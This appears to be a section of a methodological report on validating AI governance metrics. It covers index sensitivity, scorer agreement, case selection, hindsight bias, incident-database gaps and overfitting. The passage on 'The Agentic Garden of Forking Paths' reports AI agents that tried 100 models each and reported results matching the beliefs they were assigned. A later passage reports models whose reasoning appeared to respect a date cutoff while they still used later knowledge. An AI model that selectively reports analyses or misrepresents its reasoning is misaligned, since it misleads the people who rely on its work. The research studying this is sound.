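To calculate the formula's share of the variance in a country's rank, for example, the analyst fixes one formula, averages the rank over all the other choices, and repeats this for each formula. The share is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the rank.

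The choice of formula mattered most, followed by the omission of an indicator and the choice of expert to set the weights. But for most countries, the separate effects of these choices added up to less than half of the variation. The rest came from combinations of choices, so a builder who varies one choice at a time can miss most of the uncertainty.

A summary statistic can also hide large changes for individual countries. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, compared rankings based on arithmetic and geometric means. The correlation was 0.982, and countries moved by only 1.13 places on average. Yet Italy fell from 24th under the arithmetic mean to 29th under the geometric mean, because it scored 55 for its research environment and 5 for professional readiness.

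### The Global Index pre-audit

The Global Index went through a statistical pre-audit with an adapted version of a Joint Research Centre tool. The pre-audit combined seven scaling methods, three sets of weights and two formulas into 42 versions of the index. Five more versions used only each country's rank on each component, for a total of 47.

The top and bottom of the ranking changed little, but the middle changed more. Even among the versions with linear scaling, 47 of the 135 countries (about 35%) moved by more than ten places. No single indicator was responsible. Removing the most influential one, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, moved countries by a combined total of 34 places, an average of about a quarter of a place per country.

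The geometric mean was among the choices that changed the rankings most, especially when combined with equal weights. But Adeleke and colleagues leave it out of the published rank intervals. These use 15 versions with linear scaling and arithmetic means, and exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. Norway is first throughout. China ranks 42nd with an interval of 40 to 72, and India 46th with an interval of 37 to 55. The intervals don't show how many versions rank India above China.

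Adeleke and colleagues argue that the narrower set is easier to interpret and matches the index's own method. They also point out that geometric means react strongly to zeros, which are common because AI policy is so new. The pre-audit had already softened this effect by adding 50 to each part of the score before taking the geometric mean and subtracting 50 afterwards. The two invented countries from the development bank example show how much difference that makes:

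| Formula | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 63 | 61 |
| Geometric mean after adding 50 | 62.6 | 54.5 |
| Plain geometric mean | 62.3 | 46.0 |

Country B, which has impressive laws but weak institutions, would get the bank's money only if its scores are combined using the arithmetic mean. The published intervals depend on the assumption that good laws can make up for weak institutions, and the bank would probably want to test that assumption most.

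The pre-audit concluded that the index is reliable, and Adeleke and colleagues call the pre-audit independent. But Adams and colleagues thank Daniela Benavente for the statistical review of the index, and Benavente also co-wrote the methodology. If that review was the pre-audit, an outside team should repeat it before anyone ties money or penalties to the ranks. This would be fairly easy because the data and scoring script are public.

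### Results that follow from assumed constants

Some scores depend mostly on numbers that their builders assumed. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) models what happens when employees use personal chatbot accounts for work. Its five maturity levels range from a simple ban to continuous monitoring with seven kinds of technical control. Its "framework gap" is the share of protection that existing governance frameworks fail to provide in practice. Because this gap depends mostly on assumed numbers, its fall from 0.77 at the first level to 0.08 at the fifth is weaker evidence for buying the controls than it looks.

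The calculation has two steps:

starting gap = 1 − 0.25 × coverage on paper

gap at a given level = starting gap × (1 − 0.90 × share of controls in use).

The 0.25 is an assumption that a company can enforce only a quarter of a framework's protections on accounts it doesn't own. The 0.90 is an assumption that the full set of controls closes 90% of the gap. At the fifth level all the controls are in use, so the gap is 0.77 × 0.10, or about 0.08. The 90% improvement in the results therefore only restates the 0.90 assumption.

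Bello and Hastings ran a sensitivity analysis that varied the first constant from 0.15 to 0.40, and the final gap stayed between 0.06 and 0.09. But they kept the second constant at 0.90. If the controls closed only half of the gap, the final gap would be about 0.39, and varying the first constant as before would give a range of 0.32 to 0.43.

The paper acknowledges that its model is not empirical and that the direction of its results is "structurally guaranteed". The model may still help explain how controls build on each other, but it can't be evidence that they work. To find that out, a company would need to measure data leaks before and after installing the controls.

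### Agreement between scorers

Many indicators, such as whether a company "empowers" its safety team, require judgement. If two people read the same documents and give different scores, the result depends partly on who did the scoring.

In the White House study, two authors independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. But two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

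κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. About 53% of the final scores were positive. If each scorer also said yes that often, chance agreement would be 0.53² + 0.47², or about 0.50, and kappa would be (0.756 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.51, which is only "moderate" on a widely used scale.

All the authors then discussed the 117 disagreements and settled on final scores. Discussion can correct misreadings, but the published table doesn't show how contested each score was. On average, the two scorers disagreed on about seven of a company's 30 indicators, and Google leads Microsoft by one. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) recommends calculating agreement before the scorers talk, as this study did, and not interpreting small gaps until agreement is known.

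Raw agreement is especially misleading when nearly every case gets the same score. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI models judging research plans agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a plan was free of ethical issues, yet kappa was below 0.25, mainly because almost all the plans had no such issues. Suppose two scorers each flag 5 of 100 plans but have only one flag in common. They agree on 92 plans, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Serious AI failures may also be rare, in which case high raw agreement would be weak evidence that scorers identify them consistently.

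On ordered scales, such as 1 to 4, a weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. The choice of weights can also change the conclusion. Two raters in *Beyond Training* (2026) scored seven ways of governing AI systems while they run. They agreed on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The study had committed to quadratic weights in advance, so the highest figure was not picked afterwards. But one more agreement would have raised the quadratic kappa to 0.87, so seven items are too few to establish much.

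Cohen's kappa works only when the same two scorers rate every case. For larger panels or missing ratings, *Measurement Without Validity* recommends other statistics, chiefly Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The paper's minimum alpha for a score that controls a deployment is 0.80. A common minimum for drawing any conclusions is 0.67.

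Expert scorers can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and their agreement (alpha) didn't come near 0.67 on any factor. For boundaries and ethical disclaimers, alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. The study attributes the disagreement to principled differences between clinical approaches, including over what an AI system should do at all. More training on the scoring guide wouldn't resolve those differences, and averaging the ratings would produce a number that may match nobody's view, so someone has to decide which approach the metric should follow.

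### A stable score for the wrong thing

A metric can pass every test in this section and still be useless. Suppose a regulator measured the quality of companies' risk management by counting the pages in their safety frameworks. Scorers would agree perfectly, and there would be no weights or formula to dispute. But a company could come first by writing a long framework with no substance.

Real metrics can have a milder form of this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* publishes a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of its 780 pairs of company and criterion, so outsiders can check every judgement. But even when scorers agree closely, the scores measure only whether commitments exist, not how good they are.

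## Choosing past cases and scoring them without hindsight

A metric with stable scores must also distinguish deployments that fail from those that don't. A retrospective test can show whether it does, but only if evaluators choose the cases fairly and score them without hindsight.

### Why failures alone can't test a metric

Political scientists have often studied revolutions and economic booms by looking only at cases where they occurred. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, objected that this supplies "only half the information needed". It shows what those cases have in common, but not whether cases without a revolution or boom have it too.

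Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour, then compared the scores with growth per person from 1960 to 1982. Across the developing world, repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. In East Asia, it accounted for 56%. Many scholars had concluded that controlling workers helps growth after noticing that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico grew quickly while their governments kept unions weak.

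East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year and African ones by 1.0%, so choosing East Asian economies was nearly the same as choosing fast-growing ones. A test of an AI metric can go wrong in the same way if, say, its failures come from policing and hiring and its non-failures from medicine. The twelve non-failures in the historical replay project were all cleared medical devices, so a metric that only detected medical paperwork might have passed.

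Another of Geddes's tests fits the four-cell table. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued from France, Russia and China that foreign military threats help set off revolutions. Treated as a metric, "faces a serious military threat" has 100% sensitivity on those three cases. Geddes turned to Latin American countries with the kind of landowners and villages that Skocpol's theory requires, and counted as threats only lost wars that brought an invasion or a loss of territory. Only one of the eight such defeats was followed by a revolution within 20 years, so the other seven flags were false positives. Two other revolutions happened without a defeat, but they are weaker evidence against Skocpol because a country can face a threat without losing a war.

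Geddes still thought studies of this kind were ideal for finding possible causes. Reading about twelve AI scandals is likewise a sensible way to come up with indicators, but testing them also requires cases that went well.

### Building the set

Suppose a regulator wants to validate a metric for software that screens job applications. The regulator would first define the population of past cases, which should match the deployments it will later use the metric to assess. The population might be every screening tool that large British employers started using between 2018 and 2022.

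Convenient lists can leave out important cases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures, covers only companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That excludes OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Next, the researchers write an inclusion rule before they look at any cases. It should specify what counts as a failure, which documents a case needs and how long a deployment must have run. Otherwise they can easily find a reason to drop an awkward case after seeing its score.

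The length of the period studied matters because a study can end at a misleading moment. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who studied Chilean inflation up to 1961, when it had just fallen from 33% to 10% in two years. Hirschman suggested that countries eventually learn to control inflation, but Chile's later figures showed no sign of this. Similarly, a screening tool that has run for six months without trouble hasn't had much time to fail.

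Researchers should take the failures from a register, such as an incident database or a list of court rulings, rather than from memory. If there are too many to study, they can take a random sample. For each failure, they then draw two or three non-failures from the same sector and period, preferably from companies of similar size. These could come from procurement records or customer lists. A deployment can go badly without appearing in an incident database, so researchers should also search complaints and court records for each non-failure.

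Researchers shouldn't match cases on anything the metric measures. For example, if the metric measures the quality of safety teams and they pair each failure with a non-failure at a company with an equally good safety team, they remove the difference the metric is supposed to detect.

Finally, the researchers record every exclusion and the reason for it. Say the rule finds 40 failures, they drop 10 for poor documentation, and the metric flags 27 of the other 30. Its sensitivity appears to be 90%. If it would have missed all 10 excluded cases, the true figure is 68%.

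### What incident databases miss

Most registers of AI failures are built from news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six hurdles between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

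A case must clear six hurdles to enter the database, and the biases at each one multiply. If one kind of harm has a 90% chance of clearing each hurdle, 53% of its cases end up in the database. If another kind has a 50% chance at each, fewer than 2% do. The first kind could therefore appear more than 30 times as often in the data, even if both are equally common.

Incident databases are very likely to include a US chatbot that goes viral for producing something shocking, but probably not a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that databases define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harms that build up over time. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence and subtle persuasion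 as examples of such harms.

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit articles, and 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. It is almost exclusively in English, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). In an earlier count by *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), Tesla and Facebook each accounted for 6% of the database's incidents. Large companies also tend to publish more policies, so a researcher who compares them with small, uneventful firms may end up testing whether the metric detects company size.

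The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor lists 9,218 incidents, against 1,460, because it uses language models to sort news stories. But it groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries from 2025 that matched their question about US chatbots and self-harm, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend. Anyone sampling from the monitor needs to merge duplicate entries first, or the same death could enter the sample several times.

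Picking the most-reported incidents isn't neutral either. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), which introduced the AI Incident Database, treated the number of reports as a rough measure of interest and noted that heavily reported incidents are usually more damaging, more sensational or both. *From Incidents to Insights* later found that the number of reports doesn't reliably measure media attention.

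Court files, regulators' decisions and complaints can fill some of these gaps, but testing a metric on database incidents shows only whether it can detect the kind of failure that reaches the news.

### The 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* samples only failures. Its researchers began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, after removing malicious misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases they considered less relevant. They then used keywords and other data to look for signs that companies had followed rules such as Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep monitoring them once they are on the market. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of such monitoring.

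It is tempting to conclude that a lack of monitoring leads to failure. But that requires the same figure for deployments that went well, which the study doesn't have. Suppose 1% of deployments fail. The table shows how likely failure would be for a deployment with no evidence of monitoring, under three guesses about the uneventful ones:

| Uneventful deployments with no evidence of monitoring | Chance of failure when evidence is missing |
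|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5% |
| 77.1% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.8% |

Missing evidence is a warning sign in the first row, uninformative in the second, and very slightly reassuring in the third. The third row is plausible because journalists have little reason to write about how a company monitors a system that works.

Missing public evidence doesn't prove non-compliance either. The paper's percentages imply that about 45 of the 480 incidents (9.4%) showed at least partial compliance with Article 72. If news reports always mention monitoring when it exists, 9.4% of the companies monitored their systems, but if they mention it only one time in ten, the figure is 94%.

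The researchers know about this problem and have a separate category for insufficient evidence, where they put 92.2% of the 219 incidents covered by the EU's data protection law. Yet they describe the 77.1% as "non-compliance", although they found only an absence of evidence. And the EU did not adopt the AI Act until June 2024, so a company whose system failed in 2021 can't have broken it.

The study judged 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring to be at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But how an incident came to light was itself one of the inputs to that judgment, so internally detected incidents were more likely to be judged compliant. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether monitoring improves anything else.

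The 77.1% figure is better evidence that outsiders can rarely tell from incident reports whether monitoring took place. To learn whether monitoring prevents failures, researchers could ask for monitoring records from the companies behind the failures and from companies that ran a matched group of deployments without failures.

### How knowing the ending changes a score

A well-chosen set of cases can still give a false result if the scorers know which ones failed. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces, with four possible outcomes for each. He told some students nothing about the result and told others that one of the four had really happened. In all 24 comparisons, students who heard an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Other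 students were told an outcome but asked to answer as if they didn't know it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points higher.

The outcome students heard also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students who heard that Britain had won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who heard that the Gurkhas had won. Hindsight can therefore influence which indicators go into a metric, as well as the scores.

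Attempts to replicate this experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failed ones. Both failed replications also measured symptoms of depression, so they may not be independent.

Other experiments are closer to what a scorer does. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 students whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter in case of floods. The precaution was worth its cost if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the students who considered this before any flood, 24% would have hired the operator, while 57% of those who knew a flood had happened said the city should have. A warning about hindsight made almost no difference (56.0% with it, 57.7% without).

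Hindsight also biases experts. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, asked 191 Dutch doctors to judge the same treatment of a patient with abdominal pain. Of those who read that the patient did badly, 44% judged the treatment adequate, compared with 84% of those who read no outcome and 88% of those who read that the patient did well. The outcome made no difference in a headache case where the care was excellent, which suggests that hindsight distorts judgments more when the quality of the decision is open to dispute.

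In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors gave decisions an average of 5.25 out of 10 after a bad outcome and 6.26 after a good one. A bias of that size can make a useless metric look good. Suppose a metric flags any company that scores below 50 for governance, and knowing about a failure takes 10 points off:

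| | Scores without hindsight | Flagged | Scores with hindsight | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five failures | 45, 52, 55, 58, 63 | 1 | 35, 42, 45, 48, 53 | 4 |
| Five non-failures | 48, 54, 57, 61, 66 | 1 | 48, 54, 57, 61, 66 | 1 |

Without hindsight, the metric flags one case in each group and can't tell them apart. With it, sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

### Admitting only earlier documents

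The basic protection against hindsight is a cut-off date. Scorers see only documents from before the failure, and preferably from before the first public sign of trouble. Each non-failure gets the same cut-off date as the failure it is paired with.

Official accident investigations can cause hindsight leakage even if every fact in them is correct. They often describe facts that were true before the accident, such as a missing safety check, but they exist only because the accident happened. Nobody investigates uneventful deployments so thoroughly, so the failures will seem to have more defects than the uneventful cases. If a regulator with inspection powers plans to use the metric, the researchers can include internal facts, but they have to search for them equally thoroughly in failures and uneventful deployments.

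Filtering a web search by date doesn't reliably exclude later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested this on nearly 400 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. With Google's date filter, 71% of the questions returned at least one page containing major later information, and 41% returned at least one that directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. Some publishers had updated old pages, while other pages linked to newer stories or had unreliable dates.

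The leaks made forecasts look much better. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), fell from 0.24 with clean documents to 0.10 with strong leaks. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, so the forecasts made with clean documents were barely better than that.

Search rankings can leak information about later events even when the pages are correctly dated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a search for "October 7" among pages from before 2022 returned prominent results about conflict in the Middle East, although that date had no special link to the conflict until 2023. A search for a company that later failed may likewise bring up its early critics. It is safer to collect the same types of document for every case, such as annual reports and published policies, from archived copies with reliable dates.

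### Hiding the outcome from scorers

One researcher can prepare the files, removing names and other identifying details, while a second scores them without knowing how many of the cases failed. This works best with obscure cases. Fischhoff chose events the students wouldn't know.

Famous cases are much harder to disguise. A scorer who reads about a consultancy using Facebook data in political campaigns will think of Cambridge Analytica, whatever the researcher blacks out. Removing enough detail to prevent that may also remove the evidence needed for scoring. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a similar problem with splitting trials so that a jury judges the defendant's care before hearing the outcome. The jury will probably realise there has been an accident.

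Scorers should therefore say after each file whether they recognised the case, and the researchers should report the results for unrecognised cases separately. Blinding has failed if a scorer can name the company, but not if they only guess that the case failed, because poor governance may be a fair clue. If scorers recognise nine of twelve failures, only three blind tests remain, and even if the metric flags all three, its true sensitivity could be as low as 37% (the 95% lower limit).

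For this reason, the main test should use little-known failures, with the famous ones as illustrations. When scorers recognise a case, factual questions ("Had the company published a monitoring plan by March 2021?") leave less room for hindsight than ratings of quality. Kamin and Rachlinski also cite studies in which people showed less bias when they had to write down reasons for other possible outcomes, though no known method removed it completely.

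A language model can score a past case without hindsight only if the outcome came after its training data ends. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models told to ignore what they knew about events after a certain date still had an advantage on questions whose answers they could have learned in training, even when their written reasoning seemed to respect the date.

### Recording sources and gaps

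Each value needs a log entry listing its source document, the document's date, the relevant passage, an archived copy and the scorer's name. The log should also distinguish between evidence that something was absent and a lack of evidence. For example, a company that told a regulator it had no monitoring plan should be recorded differently from one for which scorers couldn't find a plan.

If researchers fill the gaps with estimates (imputed values), they should report the results with and without them. Here is an invented example with twelve failures and twelve non-failures, where a low score triggers a flag:

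| Treatment of missing values | Failures flagged | Non-failures flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as absent | 10 | 5 | 83% | 58% |
| Leave out | 7 | 3 | 58% | 75% |
| Count as present | 5 | 1 | 42% | 92% |

None of these results is very good. The researchers could get both 83% sensitivity and 92% specificity only by counting gaps as absent for the failures and present for the non-failures, which is an easy mistake when they know how each case ended.

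## Measuring and limiting overfitting to known cases

A metric can pass a retrospective test simply because its designers adjusted it until it did. Overfitting means fitting a metric so closely to the cases used to build it that it does worse on new ones. Good documents and blind scoring don't prevent overfitting, because it depends on how many things the designers could adjust and how many cases they had.

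### Why a perfect fit is easy

If three companies score 20, 50 and 80 on a single indicator, and each either failed or did not, there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of outcomes, or labellings. If high scores can count as either good or bad, a cut-off can separate the failures from the non-failures in six of the eight. The exceptions are the two in which the middle company's outcome differs from that of the other two.

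With a second indicator, the three companies become points on a graph, and a straight line can separate them for all eight labellings unless the points lie in a row. With a fourth company, a line can do this for 14 of the 16 labellings.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the general rule. For p cases and N adjustable numbers (one weight per indicator, plus the cut-off), the number of labellings that a weighted score can separate perfectly is

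C(p, N) = 2 × [(p − 1 choose 0) + (p − 1 choose 1) + … + (p − 1 choose N − 1)],

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one case at a time. Sometimes the dividing line can pass exactly through the new case while still separating the old ones. A tiny shift then puts the new case on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise, one labelling remains one. Forcing the line through a point uses up one adjustable number, so the doubling happens C(p, N − 1) times, and

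C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1).

For the fourth company, that is 8 + 6 = 14.

Now suppose a metric has 15 freely weighted indicators and a cut-off, so N = 16, and its designers have 24 cases. There are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 labellings. The ones that no weights can separate are easier to count:

2 × [(23 choose 16) + … + (23 choose 23)] = 2 × 390,656 = 781,312.

That is 4.7% of the total, so the metric can fit the other 95.3% perfectly. If a coin toss decided whether each case "failed", there would still be a 95% chance that some set of weights fit all 24 cases. A perfect fit is therefore at most 1.05 times as likely for an excellent metric as for a meaningless one. A regulator who thought the metric had a 50% chance of being any good should raise that to about 51% at most after seeing a perfect fit.

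More cases help, and quite suddenly:

| Cases | Share of labellings that 15 weights and a cut-off can fit |
|---|---|
| 16 | 100% |
| 24 | 95% |
| 32 | 50% |
| 40 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.00000000004% |

At 100 cases the share is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so a perfect fit could hardly be an accident.

Cover also calculates how often a new case would be ambiguous, meaning that some sets of weights that classify every known case correctly would flag it and others wouldn't. With 24 randomly labelled cases and 15 indicators, about 94% of new cases would be ambiguous, so the known cases do little to determine how the metric will classify new ones. With 100 cases, the figure is about 17%.

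The formula assumes the cases are in general position, which roughly means they don't line up by coincidence. Yes-or-no indicators often break this assumption. For example, two cases with identical answers can never get different verdicts, so the true share for a checklist will be lower than 95%. The formula also doesn't apply directly to pass-or-fail gates, which don't add up weighted scores.

### Fixing weights or their signs beforehand

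If the designers fix all 15 weights before they look at any outcomes, they can adjust only the cut-off afterwards. The cut-off has 25 possible positions among 24 ranked cases, so the metric can fit only 25 of the 16.8 million possible labellings. A perfect fit would then be unlikely to happen by chance.

Using fewer indicators also helps limit overfitting. A metric with five free weights and a cut-off can fit 0.5% of the possible ways to label 24 cases as positive or negative, while one with three free weights and a cut-off can fit only 0.02%.

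A milder restriction is to fix only each weight's sign. For example, designers might decide that outside testing can lower a company's risk score but never raise it. Without such a rule, fitting could produce a metric that gives companies lower risk scores for refusing outside tests, just because that happened to match the known cases.

*On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons* (Legenstein and Maass, 2008) cites an earlier result that fixing the signs of the weights halves the number of random cases a weighted score can typically fit. For 15 indicators, the number drops from about 30 to about 15. Cover's formula can be adapted to give the share of possible labelings of the 24 cases that the score can fit. If each indicator is spread symmetrically around some middle value, every fixed sign acts like one more case to fit. The 24 cases then behave like 39, and the share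 falls from 95% to about 13%.

The benefit of fixing the weights' signs depends on the cases, though. Legenstein and Maass prove that fixed-sign weights can still fit every possible labelling of some sets of 15 cases. But if 15 companies rank in the same order on every indicator, such weights can fit only 16 of the 32,768 possible labellings.

### Choices that don't appear in the formula

A finished metric may have few free weights because its designers made most of their adjustments earlier. They may have tried and discarded indicators, dropped awkward cases, reworded a scoring rule or moved the cut-off. Each change made after seeing the results acts like an extra parameter.

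The effect of moving the cut-off is the easiest to calculate. If a useless indicator ranks twelve failures and twelve non-failures at random, a cut-off fixed beforehand classifies half of them correctly on average, while the best cut-off chosen afterwards averages 61%. There is a 5% chance that the best cut-off classifies at least 75% correctly. If the designers try 20 independent useless indicators, the chance that at least one reaches 75% is 64%. If they can also choose whether high or low scores predict failure for each indicator, the chance is 88%.

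Medical researchers face an extreme version of this problem because they often measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. *Merging microarray data, robust feature selection, and predicting prognosis in prostate cancer* simulated 60 patients in two groups, with 6,200 genes of pure noise. A procedure that picked useful-looking genes one by one needed only 8 to 11 to sort every patient correctly. By Cover's formula, eleven genes chosen in advance would have about one chance in 1.6 million of doing this with 60 randomly labelled patients. The procedure succeeded because it searched 6,200 candidates, and a reader who saw only the final eleven genes wouldn't know about that search.

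Changes to a rule's wording are harder to count. Suppose a metric misses one failure because the company had tested its system before release. The designers change the rule from "tested before release" to "tested by outsiders before release", and the metric catches the failure. The new rule may well be better, but six such changes could raise the number of correct verdicts from 18 out of 24 to all 24.

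Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much such choices combined can raise the false-positive rate. They simulated experiments with no real effect, using a test that should have given a false positive 5% of the time. They allowed four common kinds of flexibility: choosing between two outcomes, collecting more data if the first result was not significant, controlling for gender, and dropping one of three experimental conditions. Each alone raised the rate to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%. Someone validating a metric has close equivalents of all four options, such as changing what counts as a failure or adding a few more cases.

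With AI, this kind of search now takes very little effort. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state, but told some agents that they held pro-immigration beliefs and others that they held anti-immigration beliefs. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. The pro-immigration agents tended to find that immigration increases support for welfare, while the anti-immigration agents tended to find that it reduces support. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

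Nobody had told the agents to cheat, and 137 of their 160 reports across four research questions passed an AI review for major errors. In a sample of 40 reports, most of the human reviewers found no major error in 31. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A metric's designer could do what the agents did by adjusting weights and scoring rules, and an auditor who saw only the final version would probably not notice.

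A list of the choices would help, but *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points out that researchers rarely list their exclusions, their methods of constructing variables, or their decisions about what to report. Even a careful list may miss a lot. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a study of many research teams in which identified elements explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

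### Using the same cases twice

Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to set and test their thresholds on the same three failures, which could guarantee a good result. Suppose the cases score 0.31, 0.44 and 0.52. The 0.6 threshold would miss all three, but lowering it to 0.3 would catch them all. They could find a low enough threshold whatever the scores were, so we learn nothing from the 100% sensitivity. And because every case is a failure, there are no false alarms to discourage them from lowering the threshold further.

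The elaborate version of the score is far more flexible. It has 36 adjustable numbers, consisting of seven category weights, 28 weights for pairs of categories (counting each category paired with itself) and a constant. By Cover's rule, a formula with 36 adjustable numbers has an even chance of separating 72 randomly labelled cases. Sahoo and Chhawacharia don't say how many incidents they will use to estimate these numbers, but they name only three for validation. They sensibly include a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, but with so few cases, the penalty rather than the evidence would largely determine the weights.

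They also plan to recalibrate the thresholds every year based on outcomes. This could easily be made a fair test if the committee set the 2028 threshold using cases up to the end of 2027, then judged it only on cases from 2028. The 2028 cases could then help set the 2029 threshold, but they couldn't count as evidence for it.

### Registering the method in advance

Designers register a method by depositing a dated, public description of it before they see the results. The description should include the indicators, scoring rules, weights, cut-off, inclusion rule for cases, definition of failure, treatment of missing evidence, and the result that would count as success.

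*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) describes a framework with gates for each stage of an AI system's life, covering performance, legal compliance and environmental costs. Its evaluation protocol sets the success criteria in advance and leaves the testing for later, to avoid "post-hoc threshold tuning".

Registration lets outsiders detect changes by comparing the final method with the deposited one. Simmons and colleagues also propose requiring researchers to decide beforehand when to stop collecting data, list every variable they collected, and report the results with any excluded observations put back in.

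But registration can't remove what the designers already know. Someone who registers a test on Cambridge Analytica today knows how that case ended and may have chosen the indicators with it in mind, so the registration date proves very little. Registration works much better with a random sample of cases that the designers haven't yet looked at.

If it is too late to preregister an analysis, researchers can still show where their result falls among the results they could have reported. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which is the probability that another plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme. Suppose a metric's designers report 92% accuracy, and only 4 of 200 defensible versions of the metric are at least as accurate. The m-value is 0.02, which suggests that the designers picked a flattering version. A low m-value doesn't show that they did so on purpose, and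 it depends on which versions count as defensible.

### Leaving out a case or a sector

In a leave-one-out test, the researchers remove one case, rebuild the metric from the other 23 and apply it to the case they removed. They repeat this for every case and count the correct verdicts. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, a metric built from all 24 cases would usually fit them perfectly, but its leave-one-out accuracy would be around half.

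Each time the researchers leave a case out, they must repeat every step that used the outcomes, including the choice of indicators. If they first use all 24 cases to pick the best 15 indicators out of 200, each case they later leave out has already influenced the metric. *Analysis of Gene Expression Data Using BRB-Array Tools* lists this shortcut among the common misconceptions in its field. *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection* describes a comparison in which a shortcut of this kind produced error rates that were far too low.

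Leave-one-out tests detect overfitting in a governance metric's calculated weights, but they miss most of the overfitting that comes from choosing indicators with known cases in mind. People usually choose these indicators by hand. A computer can recalculate the weights without the Uber crash, but designers who know about the crash can't forget it and choose the indicators again.

When researchers hold out a case to test a metric, they should also hold out any related cases. If two incidents involve the same company's software, for example, the one left in may reveal the answer for the one taken out.

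Leaving out a whole sector is a harder test. A metric built on policing, hiring and finance and then tested on medicine can't succeed by recognising sector-specific paperwork. If the only non-failures are medical devices, as in the headline test of the historical replay project, removing medicine leaves only failures. The metric then can't be rebuilt sensibly, which is useful to know about the cases. If a metric does well in most sectors and badly in one, it may be overfitted or that sector may fail for different reasons, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

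### Shuffling the labels

A label-shuffling test, or permutation test, estimates how well the same procedure would do if the evidence were unrelated to the outcomes. Researchers keep the cases and their evidence but randomly reassign which cases "failed". They then rebuild the metric from scratch, record its accuracy, and repeat the whole process, including the shuffle, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs that do at least as well as the real one. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe it as a test of whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data.

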